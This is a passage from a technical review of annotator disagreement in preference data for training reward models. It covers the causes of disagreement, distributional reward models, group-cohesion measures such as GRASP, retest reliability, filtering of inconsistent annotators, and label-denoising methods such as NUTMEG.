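| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Refusals: safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals: the model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Both responses refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
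| False statements and other errors | 14% | 24% |

In a typical dispute over length, the two responses address whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One has 356 words and the other 53.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than annotator error. The evidence supports this, but they inferred the causes from the texts without asking the annotators. Also, when three of the researchers coded 50 new comparisons from each dataset, they agreed only moderately. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2 when the whole set of causes had to match. A measure that gives credit for partial matches was 0.68 and 0.62, respectively. The percentages are therefore rough, though length would probably still rank first if the coding were repeated.

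The causes also suggest how a developer could reduce the loss. Users can tell the model in one sentence that they like short answers. If the prompt has several readings, the model can ask which one the user meant. If some annotators miss errors, the developer can have responses annotated more carefully.

### How reward models score divided comparisons

Developers commonly reduce the votes on each comparison to a majority label before they train a reward model. If 90% of a group prefers response 1 and five members vote, the majority picks response 1 in 99.1% of cases, so a model fitted perfectly to the majority labels also predicts 99.1%. This removes the dissenting 10% if they are mistakes, but if they reflect different tastes, the model has an excess loss of 0.159 nats on the group's actual choices. For a 60/40 split, the model predicts 68% and the excess loss is only 0.015 nats. When the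 disagreement is real, majority labels therefore raise log loss more for the group that disagrees less.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained several reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open language model, and tested them on 500 held-out comparisons from each dataset. On HelpSteer2, a reward model trained to predict the aggregated scores rated the two responses 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on the better one, and still rated them 1.34 points apart when annotators significantly preferred opposite responses.

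They then asked whether a model's predictions reveal which comparisons are divided. They measured this with AUROC, here the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen divided comparison as more divided than a randomly chosen agreed one. Guessing gives 0.5. For an ordinary reward model, a comparison ranks as more divided when its two rewards are closer.

| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
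|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, all votes | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Distribution of scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

The second row is the most informative because its model was trained on every vote. A model that predicted the true share of votes would give probabilities nearer 50% for divided comparisons, so an AUROC below 0.5 indicates excess loss. The model had not learned from those votes how divided people are on these comparisons.

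The last two rows are distributional reward models, which predict a spread of rewards for each response instead of a single number. The first kind gives each response a normal distribution with its own mean and variance. It uses the two responses' distributions to calculate how likely an annotator is to call the comparison a tie, a slight preference or a significant one. Training fits these probabilities to the annotators' votes. A comparison looks divided if the means are close relative to the standard deviations. The second kind predicts what share of annotators will give a response each score from 1 to 5, and flags responses likely to receive both 1s and 5s.

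The best distributional model on each dataset raises the AUROC by about 0.16, and the mean-and-variance model does so without losing accuracy. An earlier mean-and-variance model, from *Distributional Preference Learning*, was trained only on which response won and reached AUROCs of 0.549 and 0.573, with much lower accuracy. An AUROC of 0.65 means the model ranks a divided comparison below an agreed one 35% of the time. Some of these errors are unavoidable, because with three to five votes, whether a comparison counts as divided is partly luck. These models are not yet good enough to supply reference losses, but they could help a developer choose which comparisons need more votes.

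A normal distribution can't represent two opposed camps because it has only one peak. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) removes this restriction and finds that its predicted reward distributions have several peaks more often when people disagree more strongly.

Using language models as judges hides disagreement in another way. On MultiPref, the judge that Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of comparisons where people's preferences diverged and 73% of those where people agreed, so a dataset of such verdicts would make the divided comparisons look settled.

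Averages over many comparisons can hide disagreement too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) compares the expert and crowd annotators in MultiPref. In about one in eleven comparisons, the expert majority and the crowd majority picked opposite winners, yet both pools ranked six language models in the same order. With only four votes per comparison, chance must account for some of the reversals. But a reward model is trained on individual comparisons, so identical rankings do not show that the two pools would produce the same reward model.

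### Cohesion within and between groups

Prabhakaran and colleagues' framework GRASP measures whether disagreement follows group lines. Prabhakaran, Homan and colleagues (2023), in *GRASP*, apply it in four steps:

1. **In-group cohesion.** Take pairs of raters from the group and find how often they disagree about the same item. Divide this by the disagreement expected if ratings had nothing to do with the items, and subtract the result from 1. This is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance.
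2. **Cross-group cohesion.** Do the same with pairs made up of one rater from the group and one from outside it.
3. **Ratio.** Divide the first number by the second. Above 1, members agree more with each other than with outsiders.
4. **Permutation test.** Shuffle the demographic profiles among the raters, leaving each rater's ratings as they are, and recompute. After many shuffles, the share of results more extreme than the real one is the p-value. Ordinary tests assume independent ratings, which fails here because each rater judges many items.

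We keep the two groups from the first example, in which 90% of A and 60% of B choose response 1, and assume that the order of the responses is random in the data. We also add a group C, in which only 10% choose the response that 90% of A choose.

| Group | Compared with | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | 0.64 | 0.16 | 4 |
| B | A | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
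| A | C | 0.64 | −0.64 | −1 |

Group A is cohesive and differs from B. Its irreducible loss is low, and a model that learned mainly from B would serve it badly, so A is at risk of neglect. Group B is hardly cohesive, and even a perfect model would have a high loss on it. The ratio is misleading in the last row, where A and C want opposite things. This is the greatest risk, but the ratio falls below 1 because cross-group cohesion is negative. Reading the two measures separately is safer.

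GRASP also allows a pair of measures based on entropy, and these translate directly into preference loss. In-group negentropy is the largest possible entropy minus the entropy of the group's votes. For two responses, that is 0.693 minus the estimated irreducible loss. Cross-negentropy replaces the entropy of the group's votes with cross-entropy, which is the loss the group would have if the model predicted the outsiders' shares. The difference between the two measures is the excess loss a group would have under a model that had learned only from everyone else. It is 0.226 nats for A if the others are like B, and 0.311 for B if the others are like A. A group with low cohesion can still be neglected, and the neglect is harder to see because the group's loss would be high anyway.

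### Results by group

Prabhakaran and colleagues applied GRASP to two datasets. DICES-350 has 350 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe replies. All 104 American raters judged every conversation, after the removal of 19 unreliable ones. Neither age nor gender alone had a significant effect, and among racial and ethnic groups only Latine raters had a significant ratio. Combining race with gender revealed more:

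| Group in DICES-350 | Raters | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 9 | 0.218 | 0.173 | 1.262 |
| Latine women | 12 | 0.238 | 0.199 | 1.196 |
| Latine raters | 22 | 0.215 | 0.189 | 1.139 |
| Black women | 16 | 0.213 | 0.188 | 1.130 |
| White women | 16 | 0.114 | 0.152 | 0.752 |
| Asian women | 9 | 0.073 | 0.134 | 0.540 |

White men had the highest ratio, the only one that remained significant after correction for the number of tests. They called conversations safe almost three times as often as unsafe. Asian women agreed more with outsiders than with each other, which suggests that the label covers people with different views. Dividing such a group further might lower the irreducible loss. But with only nine people, one unusual rater could change either result.

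The second dataset, D3, is much larger. It has 4,554 social media comments, which 4,309 people from 21 countries rated for offensiveness, with about 24 ratings per comment. Here region mattered most:

| Region in D3 | In-group cohesion | Cross-group cohesion | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.142 | 0.104 | 1.361 |
| North America | 0.143 | 0.110 | 1.307 |
| Western Europe | 0.135 | 0.111 | 1.222 |
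| Arab culture | 0.133 | 0.113 | 1.174 |
| Latin America | 0.129 | 0.112 | 1.152 |
| Oceania | 0.118 | 0.103 | 1.145 |
| Indian cultural sphere | 0.103 | 0.099 | 1.043 |
| Sinosphere | 0.087 | 0.087 | 1.002 |

The first six ratios are significant. The Sinosphere, the region of Chinese cultural influence, looks like one divided population until its raters are split by age. Raters over 50 had an in-group cohesion of 0.137 and a ratio of 2.225, whereas those between 30 and 50 had 0.033 and 0.405. A developer who treated the region as a single group would see a high loss and could easily assume it was irreducible.

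All the numbers in both tables are strikingly low. In DICES-350, raters chose "safe" about twice as often as "unsafe." At that rate, the figures for Latine raters imply that two Latine raters disagree on roughly 35% of conversations, and a Latine and a non-Latine rater on roughly 36%. The difference is statistically detectable, but nearly all the disagreement is within the group.

The results also vary with the data and the measure. *Rater Cohesion and Quality from a Vicarious Perspective* (Pandita, Weerasooriya and colleagues, 2024) used GRASP on American political groups in two sets of online comments. Independents had higher in-group cohesion than random groups in both. Women had lower in-group cohesion than expected in one set and higher in the other. In the second set, Republicans were less cohesive than random groups by Krippendorff's alpha but more cohesive by negentropy. Each comment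 in that set had only five raters, so a subgroup often had a single vote. The bias from so few votes makes small subgroups look united, so their cohesion scores mean little except in comparison with shuffled groups of the same size.

Prabhakaran and colleagues acknowledge that statistics of this kind can't distinguish a principled minority from badly trained raters, and they leave separating good disagreement from bad to further work.

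### How much does a demographic label predict?

The ecological fallacy is the assumption that a difference between group averages reveals much about any one member. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) tested how much demographic labels help to predict individual ratings, using 111,780 toxicity ratings by 5,002 Americans. Their baseline was a language model with a separate output layer for each annotator. They then added layers shared by annotators of the same gender, age group, education or sexual orientation. As a control, they randomly assigned annotators to groups of the same sizes.

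The demographic layers did not significantly improve performance. For women, the F1 score, which here gives toxic and non-toxic ratings equal weight, was 62.2 for the baseline, 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random groups. For men, the scores were 68.0, 67.7 and 67.6. The six-point gap between men and women is not evidence of neglect, because the two groups mostly rated different comments.

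This finding is compatible with the significant results from GRASP. Suppose 62% of women and 58% of men choose response 1. About 2,400 independent choices from each are enough to detect the difference with 80% probability. Yet telling a model the user's gender would lower its loss by less than 0.001 nats. In the earlier group with two types of members, knowing a person's type lowered the loss by 0.205 nats, about 250 times as much.

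The study is narrower than its title suggests. The baseline had already learned from each annotator's other ratings, so the experiment shows that a label adds little to a personal history. It does not show how useful a label is for a new user with no rating history, and Orlikowski and colleagues say that group membership can serve as a starting estimate. They also tested one attribute at a time, with a small model and a broad notion of toxicity. Labels might matter more for comments about the labeled groups.

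*Beyond Demographics* (Orlikowski et al., 2025) found that fine-tuning large language models on annotators' gender, age, race and education did not significantly improve predictions of their individual ratings. Fine-tuning on a person's own annotations improved predictions by a relatively large margin.

*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) tests whether a language model's labels disagree more often with annotators from some demographic groups than with those from others. In three datasets, none of 21 tests was significant after correction. But error rates, like losses, combine disagreement and neglect, so equal rates do not prove that the model serves the groups equally well.

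Demographic groups may be the wrong units for group-robust training. If most disagreement is within each group, raising a group's weight mainly moves the model towards the average of people who want different things. Groups based on past choices, such as users who prefer short answers, would be more cohesive and further apart, so their irreducible losses would be lower and a high loss would be a better sign of neglect. The exception is a demographic group that is cohesive on particular topics. Averaging over all topics could hide that cohesion.

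### Experts who share a profession

One might expect people with the same professional training to agree more than people of the same age or gender. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) had three certified psychiatrists rate 360 chatbot responses to invented mental health messages. After practicing with the scales together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, such as empathy and potential harm.

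Agreement was poor on every factor. The intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between responses, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295, and values below 0.40 are conventionally considered poor. Raters disagreed more about responses that risked supporting suicidal thoughts (0.598 points on average) than about those on attention deficit disorder (0.461). They disagreed as much about responses on hallucinations as about those on suicide.

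The raters agreed least on whether the chatbot made its limitations clear. Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 96% of those that Rater A gave a 4. In interviews, Rater C explained that a high score required an explicit reminder that the user was talking to an AI. Rater A was satisfied if the response recommended professional help and did not pose as therapy.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that averaging the scores produces a standard that none of the experts holds. That is convincing for this factor, where averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which fits neither view. A model can't predict these scores well from the label "psychiatrist" alone. With the rater's identity as well, it can predict 2 for every response C rated and be correct on 92% of them.

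For preference learning, the low correlations overstate the problem. The version of the correlation that Jafari and colleagues report counts it as disagreement when one rater scores everything lower than another, even if both rank the responses in the same order. A constant difference cancels when each rater compares two responses. On this factor, Rater C would call at least 85% of pairs a tie, so where Rater A has a preference, Rater C would usually be indifferent and would seldom prefer the other response. The study also has only three raters, who explained their reasons after the scoring. They rated each response once, so we can't tell how stable their scores are.

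### When several responses are acceptable

A forced choice between two responses can make people look more opposed than they are. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) let 20 Malaysians accept or reject each response separately. Three people judged three responses to each of 107 prompts. The prompts covered topics such as religion, language and work, on which Malaysians have different but legitimate views. For example, a person asked when the country became independent may think of 1957, when the Federation of Malaya did, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

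For 79% of the prompts, a majority supported at least two of the three responses. A procedure that keeps only the winner would discard the others. Chua and colleagues interpret this as a hidden consensus, which a forced choice can't reveal because it always produces a winner.

The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each participant had accepted each response with that probability, regardless of its content, about 80% of prompts would have had two or more majority-supported responses. The figure therefore shows that participants were easy to satisfy but can't show that they agreed on which responses were good. Their written reasons better support the claim that the discarded responses had merit. For instance, one response about whether to show solidarity with Gaza at work was accepted because it weighed moral principle against the risk to a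 career.

The study nevertheless shows that a high preference loss can have different causes. If everyone accepts both responses and picks between them almost at random, the group's loss is close to 0.693 nats. It is equally high if half the group finds the first response unacceptable and the other half finds the second unacceptable. Researchers can't tell these groups apart from preference pairs alone, but they can by asking people whether they would accept each response.

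## Repeated measurement: unstable answers against lasting differences

Most of the votes and ratings discussed so far come from people who answered each question once. When a group's answers are split, this data can't show whether its members hold different views or whether each person's answer changes from one time to the next. To find out, a developer has to ask the same people to judge the same comparison again.

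### What one answer per person leaves open

Suppose every member of one group is indifferent between two responses and picks one at random with equal probability. In another group, half the members always prefer response 1 and half always prefer response 2. If a developer asks ten randomly chosen members of either group, each answer has a 50% chance of being response 1, independently of the others. The number of votes for response 1 therefore has the same distribution in both groups, and asking more members would only estimate the 50% more precisely.

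Camps can show up indirectly when each person judges many comparisons, because someone who has picked the shorter response nine times will probably pick it a tenth time. This works only for tastes that carry over from one comparison to the next, so it can't reveal a firm opinion about a single prompt.

### Splitting the variance

Let $p_i$ be the probability that person $i$ chooses response 1, and let $p$ be the average of $p_i$ over the group. The average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ is $p$ minus the average of $p_i^2$, and the variance of $p_i$ is the average of $p_i^2$ minus $p^2$. Adding the two gives

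$$\underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{total variance}} \;=\; \underbrace{\text{average of } p_i(1-p_i)}_{\text{self-inconsistency}} \;+\; \underbrace{\text{variance of } p_i}_{\text{within-group disagreement}}$$

The total variance is half the rate at which two people differ, and self-inconsistency is half the rate at which one person reverses when asked again. If two people differ 48% of the time and one person reverses 10% of the time, the total variance is 0.24, of which 0.05 is self-inconsistency and 0.19 is within-group disagreement.

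Each group in this table chooses response 1 in 60% of cases:

| Group | Two people differ | One person reverses | Self-inconsistency | Within-group disagreement | Lowest log loss if the model knows the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone chooses response 1 with probability 0.6 | 48% | 48% | 0.24 | 0 | 0.673 |
| Half choose it with probability 0.9, half with 0.3 | 48% | 30% | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.468 |
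| Mostly firm members | 48% | 10% | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.139 to 0.207 |
| Two camps that never waver | 48% | 0% | 0 | 0.24 | 0 |

A model given only the group has an irreducible loss of 0.673 nats in every row. Giving it the person's identity as well does not lower that loss in the first row, but lowers it by at least 0.466 nats in the third. (The reversal rate bounds the log loss through the same formula as the disagreement rate between two raters.) A developer can therefore use the split between unstable answers and lasting differences to judge whether learning about individual users is worthwhile.

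Survey researchers and psychologists have long worked this way. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) applies their methods to annotation. It gives the example of a person who watches three hours of television a day but reports two hours in one survey and four in the next. Classical test theory defines reliability as the share of variance that comes from lasting differences between people. In the third row, that share is 79%.

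### Memory, habit and changes of mind

The split assumes that people do not remember their first answer. If members of the first group remember and repeat three quarters of their answers, their reversal rate falls from 48% to 12%, and their unstable answers look like a lasting disagreement between two subgroups.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) analyzes contracts that tie annotators' pay to how often they give the same label to the same preference pair. Differences between annotators don't affect this measure, because both labels come from the same person. But such a contract gives annotators a reason to memorize their answers or follow a simple rule, like picking the longer response.

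The other assumption is that nobody really changes their mind between sessions, since the formula counts a lasting change as self-inconsistency. A third session can help detect such changes. If people only waver, their answers differ equally often between any two sessions. If 10% of them really change their minds between each session and the next, answers differ 10% of the time between consecutive sessions but 18% of the time between the first and third.

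Some people also favor a position on the screen. Someone who always picks the left response looks consistent if the order stays the same, but reverses their preference every time the developer swaps it. Someone answering at random would reverse about half the time, so a reversal rate well above 50% on swapped pairs suggests a position habit.

### What people do when asked again

Few studies have measured, on the same items, both how often people change their own answers and how often they disagree with each other. Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022) come close in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*. They asked people how likely it was, from 0% to 100%, that a still image came from a video of a particular event, such as a wedding. Five months later, five of the annotators each rated 60 of their images again. The correlation between a person's first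 and second ratings averaged 0.788, compared with 0.673 between different people.

If these correlations are read as shares of variance, 67% of the variation comes from differences between images that everyone perceives, 12% from lasting differences between people, and 21% from individuals changing their own answers. These changes would then account for nearly two thirds of the disagreement. The split is rough because rank correlations ignore any tendency of a person to rate everything higher, and only five people took part.

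*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to preference learning. Its participants compared two answers to questions they had put to ChatGPT, one that drew on their personal history and one that did not. Ten of them judged 75 of these comparisons again after three days and preferred the same response in 68%. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. In some of the other 32%, they may have answered "about the same" the second time, so the rate of true reversals could be much lower than 32%.

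Even a rough retest rate helps in judging a model. The paper's own reward model, tested only on strong preferences, predicted 72.8% of them. If people repeat 74% of such choices, and both answers are equally noisy, the best possible predictor would be right 74% to 85% of the time. Between 1 and 12 percentage points of the model's 27% error rate would then be avoidable, and the rest would come from people's inconsistency with themselves. But the 74% rests on only 46 comparisons. Since every participant judged answers to their own questions, the data also don't measure how much different people would disagree about the same pair.

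Other studies point towards lasting differences. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated pairs of responses on a five-point scale, then rated some of them again after a substantial delay with the order swapped. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average. Correlations between annotators were 0.69 for judgments of form and 0.45 for judgments of meaning. This suggests that annotators have steady standards that differ from person to person. The rating changes and the correlations are not directly comparable, though, because ratings that cluster at one end of a scale will change little even if people answer carelessly.

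*Understanding and Predicting Human Label Variation in Natural Language Inference through Explanation* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion without repeated measurements. Annotators judged whether one sentence follows from another and could choose more than one label, but they chose a single label 83% of the time. The paper infers that most of the variation lies between individuals. This is weaker evidence, since a person who is sure of an answer today may still give a different one next month.

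Stability also depends on what people have to judge. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels, such as "exchange" or "return." The expert did this three times, at intervals of five weeks to ten months. Cohen's kappa between the readings was 0.47 to 0.73 for the segment boundaries but only 0.17 to 0.29 for the labels, even though the expert had invented the labels. In two of the myths, the expert often started the same label one step earlier or later, so the changes were not random. One reader can't represent people in general, but the gap suggests that a reversal rate measured on one task may not apply to another.

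### Four kinds of response

A reversal rate does not show why people change their answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on sixty years of survey research to distinguish four kinds of response. In 1964, Philip Converse found that many people gave nearly random answers when interviewers repeated a political question months later, apparently because they had no opinion.

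| Type | What lies behind the answer | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference | Large swings when the same item returns | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment made on the spot from whatever stands out | Changes with the wording | Ask better questions and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | Misreading or confusion about the task | High scores for obvious failures | Fix the task or screen annotators |
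| Genuine preference | A real attitude, sometimes still unsettled | Stable over time and across wordings | Use it for training |

They propose that developers test consistency by repeating an item later, rewording it, changing the order of presentation, or comparing a person's answers to different items that involve the same value.

An unstable answer can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who chooses a response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. In the Bradley-Terry model, that rate corresponds to a reward gap of 1.1. Purely random answers also do little harm, since they correctly teach the model that the two rewards are equal. Answers that depend on something irrelevant, such as the order of the responses, do more harm because a model can learn that pattern as if it were a preference.

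Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people chat with language models and score the responses. The researchers examined 683 pairs of scores in which the same person had rated responses to near-identical prompts. In 136 pairs (20%), the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, they counted 24,138 such differences among 43,933 pairs (55%). Neither figure is a reversal rate. Only 65 of the 136 pairs involved the same response, and a person may have good reasons for scoring different responses differently.

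In 44 cases the prompt, response and model were identical, but the scores differed by 35 points on average. The researchers classified 25 of these cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another was asked to score a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive, and gave it 87 and then 54.

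These counts leave out the identical items that people scored consistently, so they show that large swings happen but not how often. The types are also partly a matter of definition, because Ghafouri and colleagues assigned them by judging the content. They labeled all 18 swings on greetings and similar small talk as non-attitudes because they could think of no preference that would explain the swings. They acknowledge that an absent preference and a very unstable one can produce the same scores.

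Their other dataset comes from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 prompts from 0 to 100. No prompt appears twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared similar ones. For three pairs that they considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to one request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to another such request.

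It is unclear whether the wording alone caused this. The average rating was 80 for the first reactor prompt and 65 for the second, so many annotators may have seen a real difference between them. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent.

### Filtering out inconsistent people

If some answers carry no information, a developer may want to remove the people who give them. Ghafouri and colleagues report in their abstract that filtering out highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm label for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller effects.

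When the annotators were split at the median of an inconsistency score, the more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by about half that gap, or 6.6 points.

For the labels, they repeatedly drew five annotators and took the majority vote. Drawing from only the consistent half, rather than from everyone, changed the label of 17 prompts, and drawing from only the inconsistent half changed 11. Keeping only the consistent annotators therefore flipped 11% of the 150 prompts, and the share comes close to 18.6% only if the two counts are added. A random half of the annotators would also flip some prompts with ratings near the cutoff of 50, so inconsistency itself probably accounts for less than 11%.

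The score is the variance of a person's ratings over different prompts on one theme, such as privacy, divided by the variance over random sets of that person's ratings. It therefore also does not measure whether people repeat their answers. Someone who rates every prompt about children near 90 and every prompt about finance near 30 gets a low score and counts as consistent. Someone who distinguishes mild from severe prompts within each theme gets a higher score, even if they would give the same ratings again next month.

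Such a filter could easily remove real views, because less consistent annotators also tended to give lower harm ratings. The correlation between the inconsistency score and an annotator's mean harm rating was −0.65. If both follow a bell curve, dropping the less consistent half of annotators removes about 73% of the more permissive half. Ghafouri and colleagues interpret the correlation to mean that unstable annotators are biased towards permissive judgments. It could equally mean that permissive people look more closely at each prompt, or that strict people's ratings have less room to vary near the top of the scale.

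Li and colleagues found that more educated, male and liberal annotators gave lower harm ratings, which suggests that permissiveness is partly a lasting outlook. But even together with the psychological measures, these traits account for only about 2% of the variance in ratings, and Ghafouri and colleagues could not predict inconsistency from these traits. The filter is therefore more likely to remove a viewpoint than a demographic group.

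A filter based on true repeats has a subtler problem. Suppose 30% of a group always choose response 1, 10% always choose response 2, and the remaining 60% choose between them at random with equal probability. Response 1 then gets 60% of the choices. If the developer could identify and drop everyone who chooses at random, response 1's share would rise to 75% and the group's irreducible loss would fall from 0.673 to 0.562 nats. Dropping them is reasonable for learning what people with firm preferences want. But if the developer uses 0.562 as the reference loss and still measures the model on everyone's choices, the group will seem neglected when it is not.

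Repeats also give a more precise estimate of a group's reversal rate than of an individual's. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person and at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat. With 20 repeats, 13% of people whose true reversal rate is 10% will reverse at least four times, so excluding everyone with four or more reversals would remove many ordinary annotators. Fifty such people provide 1,000 repeats in total, which is enough to estimate the group's rate to within about two percentage points.

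Repeating a question doesn't reveal whether people understand it differently. "Helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. If each sticks to one meaning, all three pass every consistency test, and the variance split counts their differences as within-group disagreement. The psychiatrists who disagreed about what it means for a chatbot to make its limitations clear might pass too. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical checks of whether an item works the same way in different populations. A developer can also ask about each meaning separately. If the disagreement then disappears, the ambiguous wording caused it, and asking separate questions fixes it with less work than training a separate model for each person.

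### One true label per subgroup

Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025), in *NUTMEG*, try to separate noise from disagreement without asking anyone twice. Their method uses annotators' group membership and a statistical model of how labels arise:

1. Each item has one true label for each subgroup. Before seeing any data, the model treats all labels as equally likely.
2. Each annotator has a competence $\theta_j$, the probability of answering an item properly.
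3. An annotator who answers properly gives the subgroup's true label. Otherwise the annotator "spams," drawing a label from a personal habit, such as mostly picking the first option.

A fitting algorithm then searches for the competences, habits and true labels that best explain the data. MACE, an earlier method from 2013, works similarly but assumes each item has a single true label for everyone, so it tends to rate annotators in a dissenting minority as incompetent.

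Ivey and colleagues tested NUTMEG on simulated data with 150 annotators, 80% in a majority group and 20% in a minority, and 500 items with five labels each. They varied how often the two groups truly disagreed and how much annotators spammed. NUTMEG's competence estimates correlated with the true values at 0.81 on average, compared with 0.58 for MACE. As the groups disagreed on more items, the older methods recovered fewer of the minority's labels, while NUTMEG still recovered most of them.

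Small groups remained difficult. With five labels per item, a third of the items have no label from a 20% minority. In a second simulation, five labels per item were enough for 92% accuracy on a subgroup with 30% of the annotators, but a subgroup with 10% needed more than 15. NUTMEG also overestimated disagreement when there was almost none, so a developer could mistake some spam for a difference between groups.

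These simulations can't test NUTMEG's central assumption, that each subgroup has one true label per item, because Ivey and colleagues generated the data from it. Under that assumption, all disagreement within a subgroup must be spam. Consider a subgroup in which 60% always prefer the detailed response and 40% always prefer the short one. With enough data, NUTMEG takes the detailed response as the true label every time and rates the 40% as almost pure spammers. If instead every member chose the detailed response 60% of the time, NUTMEG would infer the same labels and give everyone a competence of about 20%. If a preference model learned from these labels to predict 95% for the detailed response, its loss on the subgroup's actual choices would be 1.229 nats, 0.556 above the irreducible loss, and the cleaned data would have caused this neglect.

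*Who and What?* (2026) gives reason to expect such cases, because in its analysis differences between individuals on particular items appear to explain label variation better than annotators' characteristics do. NUTMEG would treat most of that variation as spam. Ivey and colleagues recognize that real groups vary internally and mention grouping annotators by their past labels instead of by demographics. This would separate two groups that disagree consistently, but not people who disagree only about a particular item.

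The test on real labels had mixed results. Ivey and colleagues used POPQUORN, a dataset of politeness and offensiveness ratings, to train classifiers that predict how each demographic subgroup labels a text. They compared the predictions with the unfiltered labels of new annotators. For politeness, training on NUTMEG's labels gave better predictions than training on majority votes, MACE's labels or every individual label. For offensiveness, the methods did not differ significantly. The politeness result shows that removing supposed spam can help predict even unfiltered labels, but a developer can't assume that it will on another task.

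### Asking annotators to check themselves

Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, let the annotators themselves decide which labels are errors. Four annotators judged 500 pairs of sentences, choosing whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They could give several labels, each with a one-sentence explanation, and produced 1,933 explanations. At least a month later, each annotator saw all the explanations, including their own, without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label. A label counts as an error if every annotator who gave it rejects their own explanation for it.

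One pair of sentences concerns the price of newspaper inserts, which is as low as 5 or 6 cents in the first sentence and as high as $5 in the second. One annotator labeled this an implication, apparently after misreading cents as dollars, but later rejected the explanation for that label, as did the other three annotators. Nobody rejected the label "neither," since the lowest price doesn't determine the highest.

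Annotators stood by 1,712 of their explanations, or 89%. Removing the errors raised agreement on Krippendorff's alpha from 0.35 to 0.50 and lowered the average number of different labels per item from 1.76 to 1.50, so about a third of the labels beyond the first were errors. A separate test kept an explanation only if at least two of the other three annotators accepted it, regardless of its author's own verdict. Agreement under that test was higher, at 0.69, partly because the test tends to remove minority readings whether or not they are mistaken.

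This self-check catches misreadings that a blind repeat might count as wavering, but it is not a retest. Annotators saw each other's reasons before judging their own, so some may have changed their minds. A person can also find an old explanation sensible without choosing the same label again. The items came from a collection of disputed cases, which probably makes both errors and real disagreement more common than usual.

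Chew and colleagues reanalyzed these data and concluded that stable differences between annotators explain the disagreement better than difficult items do. Their results depend heavily on what counts as an error. When they counted departures from the consensus, items varied more than annotators, with standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the log-odds scale. When they counted labels that annotators themselves rejected, the order reversed, with 0.05 for items and 1.19 for annotators. The second comparison is based on four people and mainly shows that some of them reject their own labels more readily than others do, which is not the same as holding different views.

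Chew and colleagues found more convincing evidence when they analyzed who accepted whose explanations. Some pairs of annotators accepted each other's explanations more often than their general strictness and the difficulty of the items would predict. The researchers caution that such pairs may share a shortcut or the same training rather than a point of view, and that with few annotators and few repeats, a model can attribute variation to the wrong source.

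For preference data, a developer could run the two checks in sequence. People would first judge a comparison again without seeing their earlier choice, so that it doesn't influence the reversal rate. Those who reversed would then see both of their choices and explain the change. Someone who had overlooked a mistake in one response made an error, someone who finds both responses fine is indifferent, and someone who now wants something different has changed their mind.

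## Training experiments with group-robust preference methods

Vote counts and repeated measurements can show how much of a group's loss no model could remove, but the published training experiments make little use of them. The best-known method ranks groups by raw preference loss, and its main test on real opinions used training data that left out all disagreement within groups.

### How group-robust DPO and IPO work

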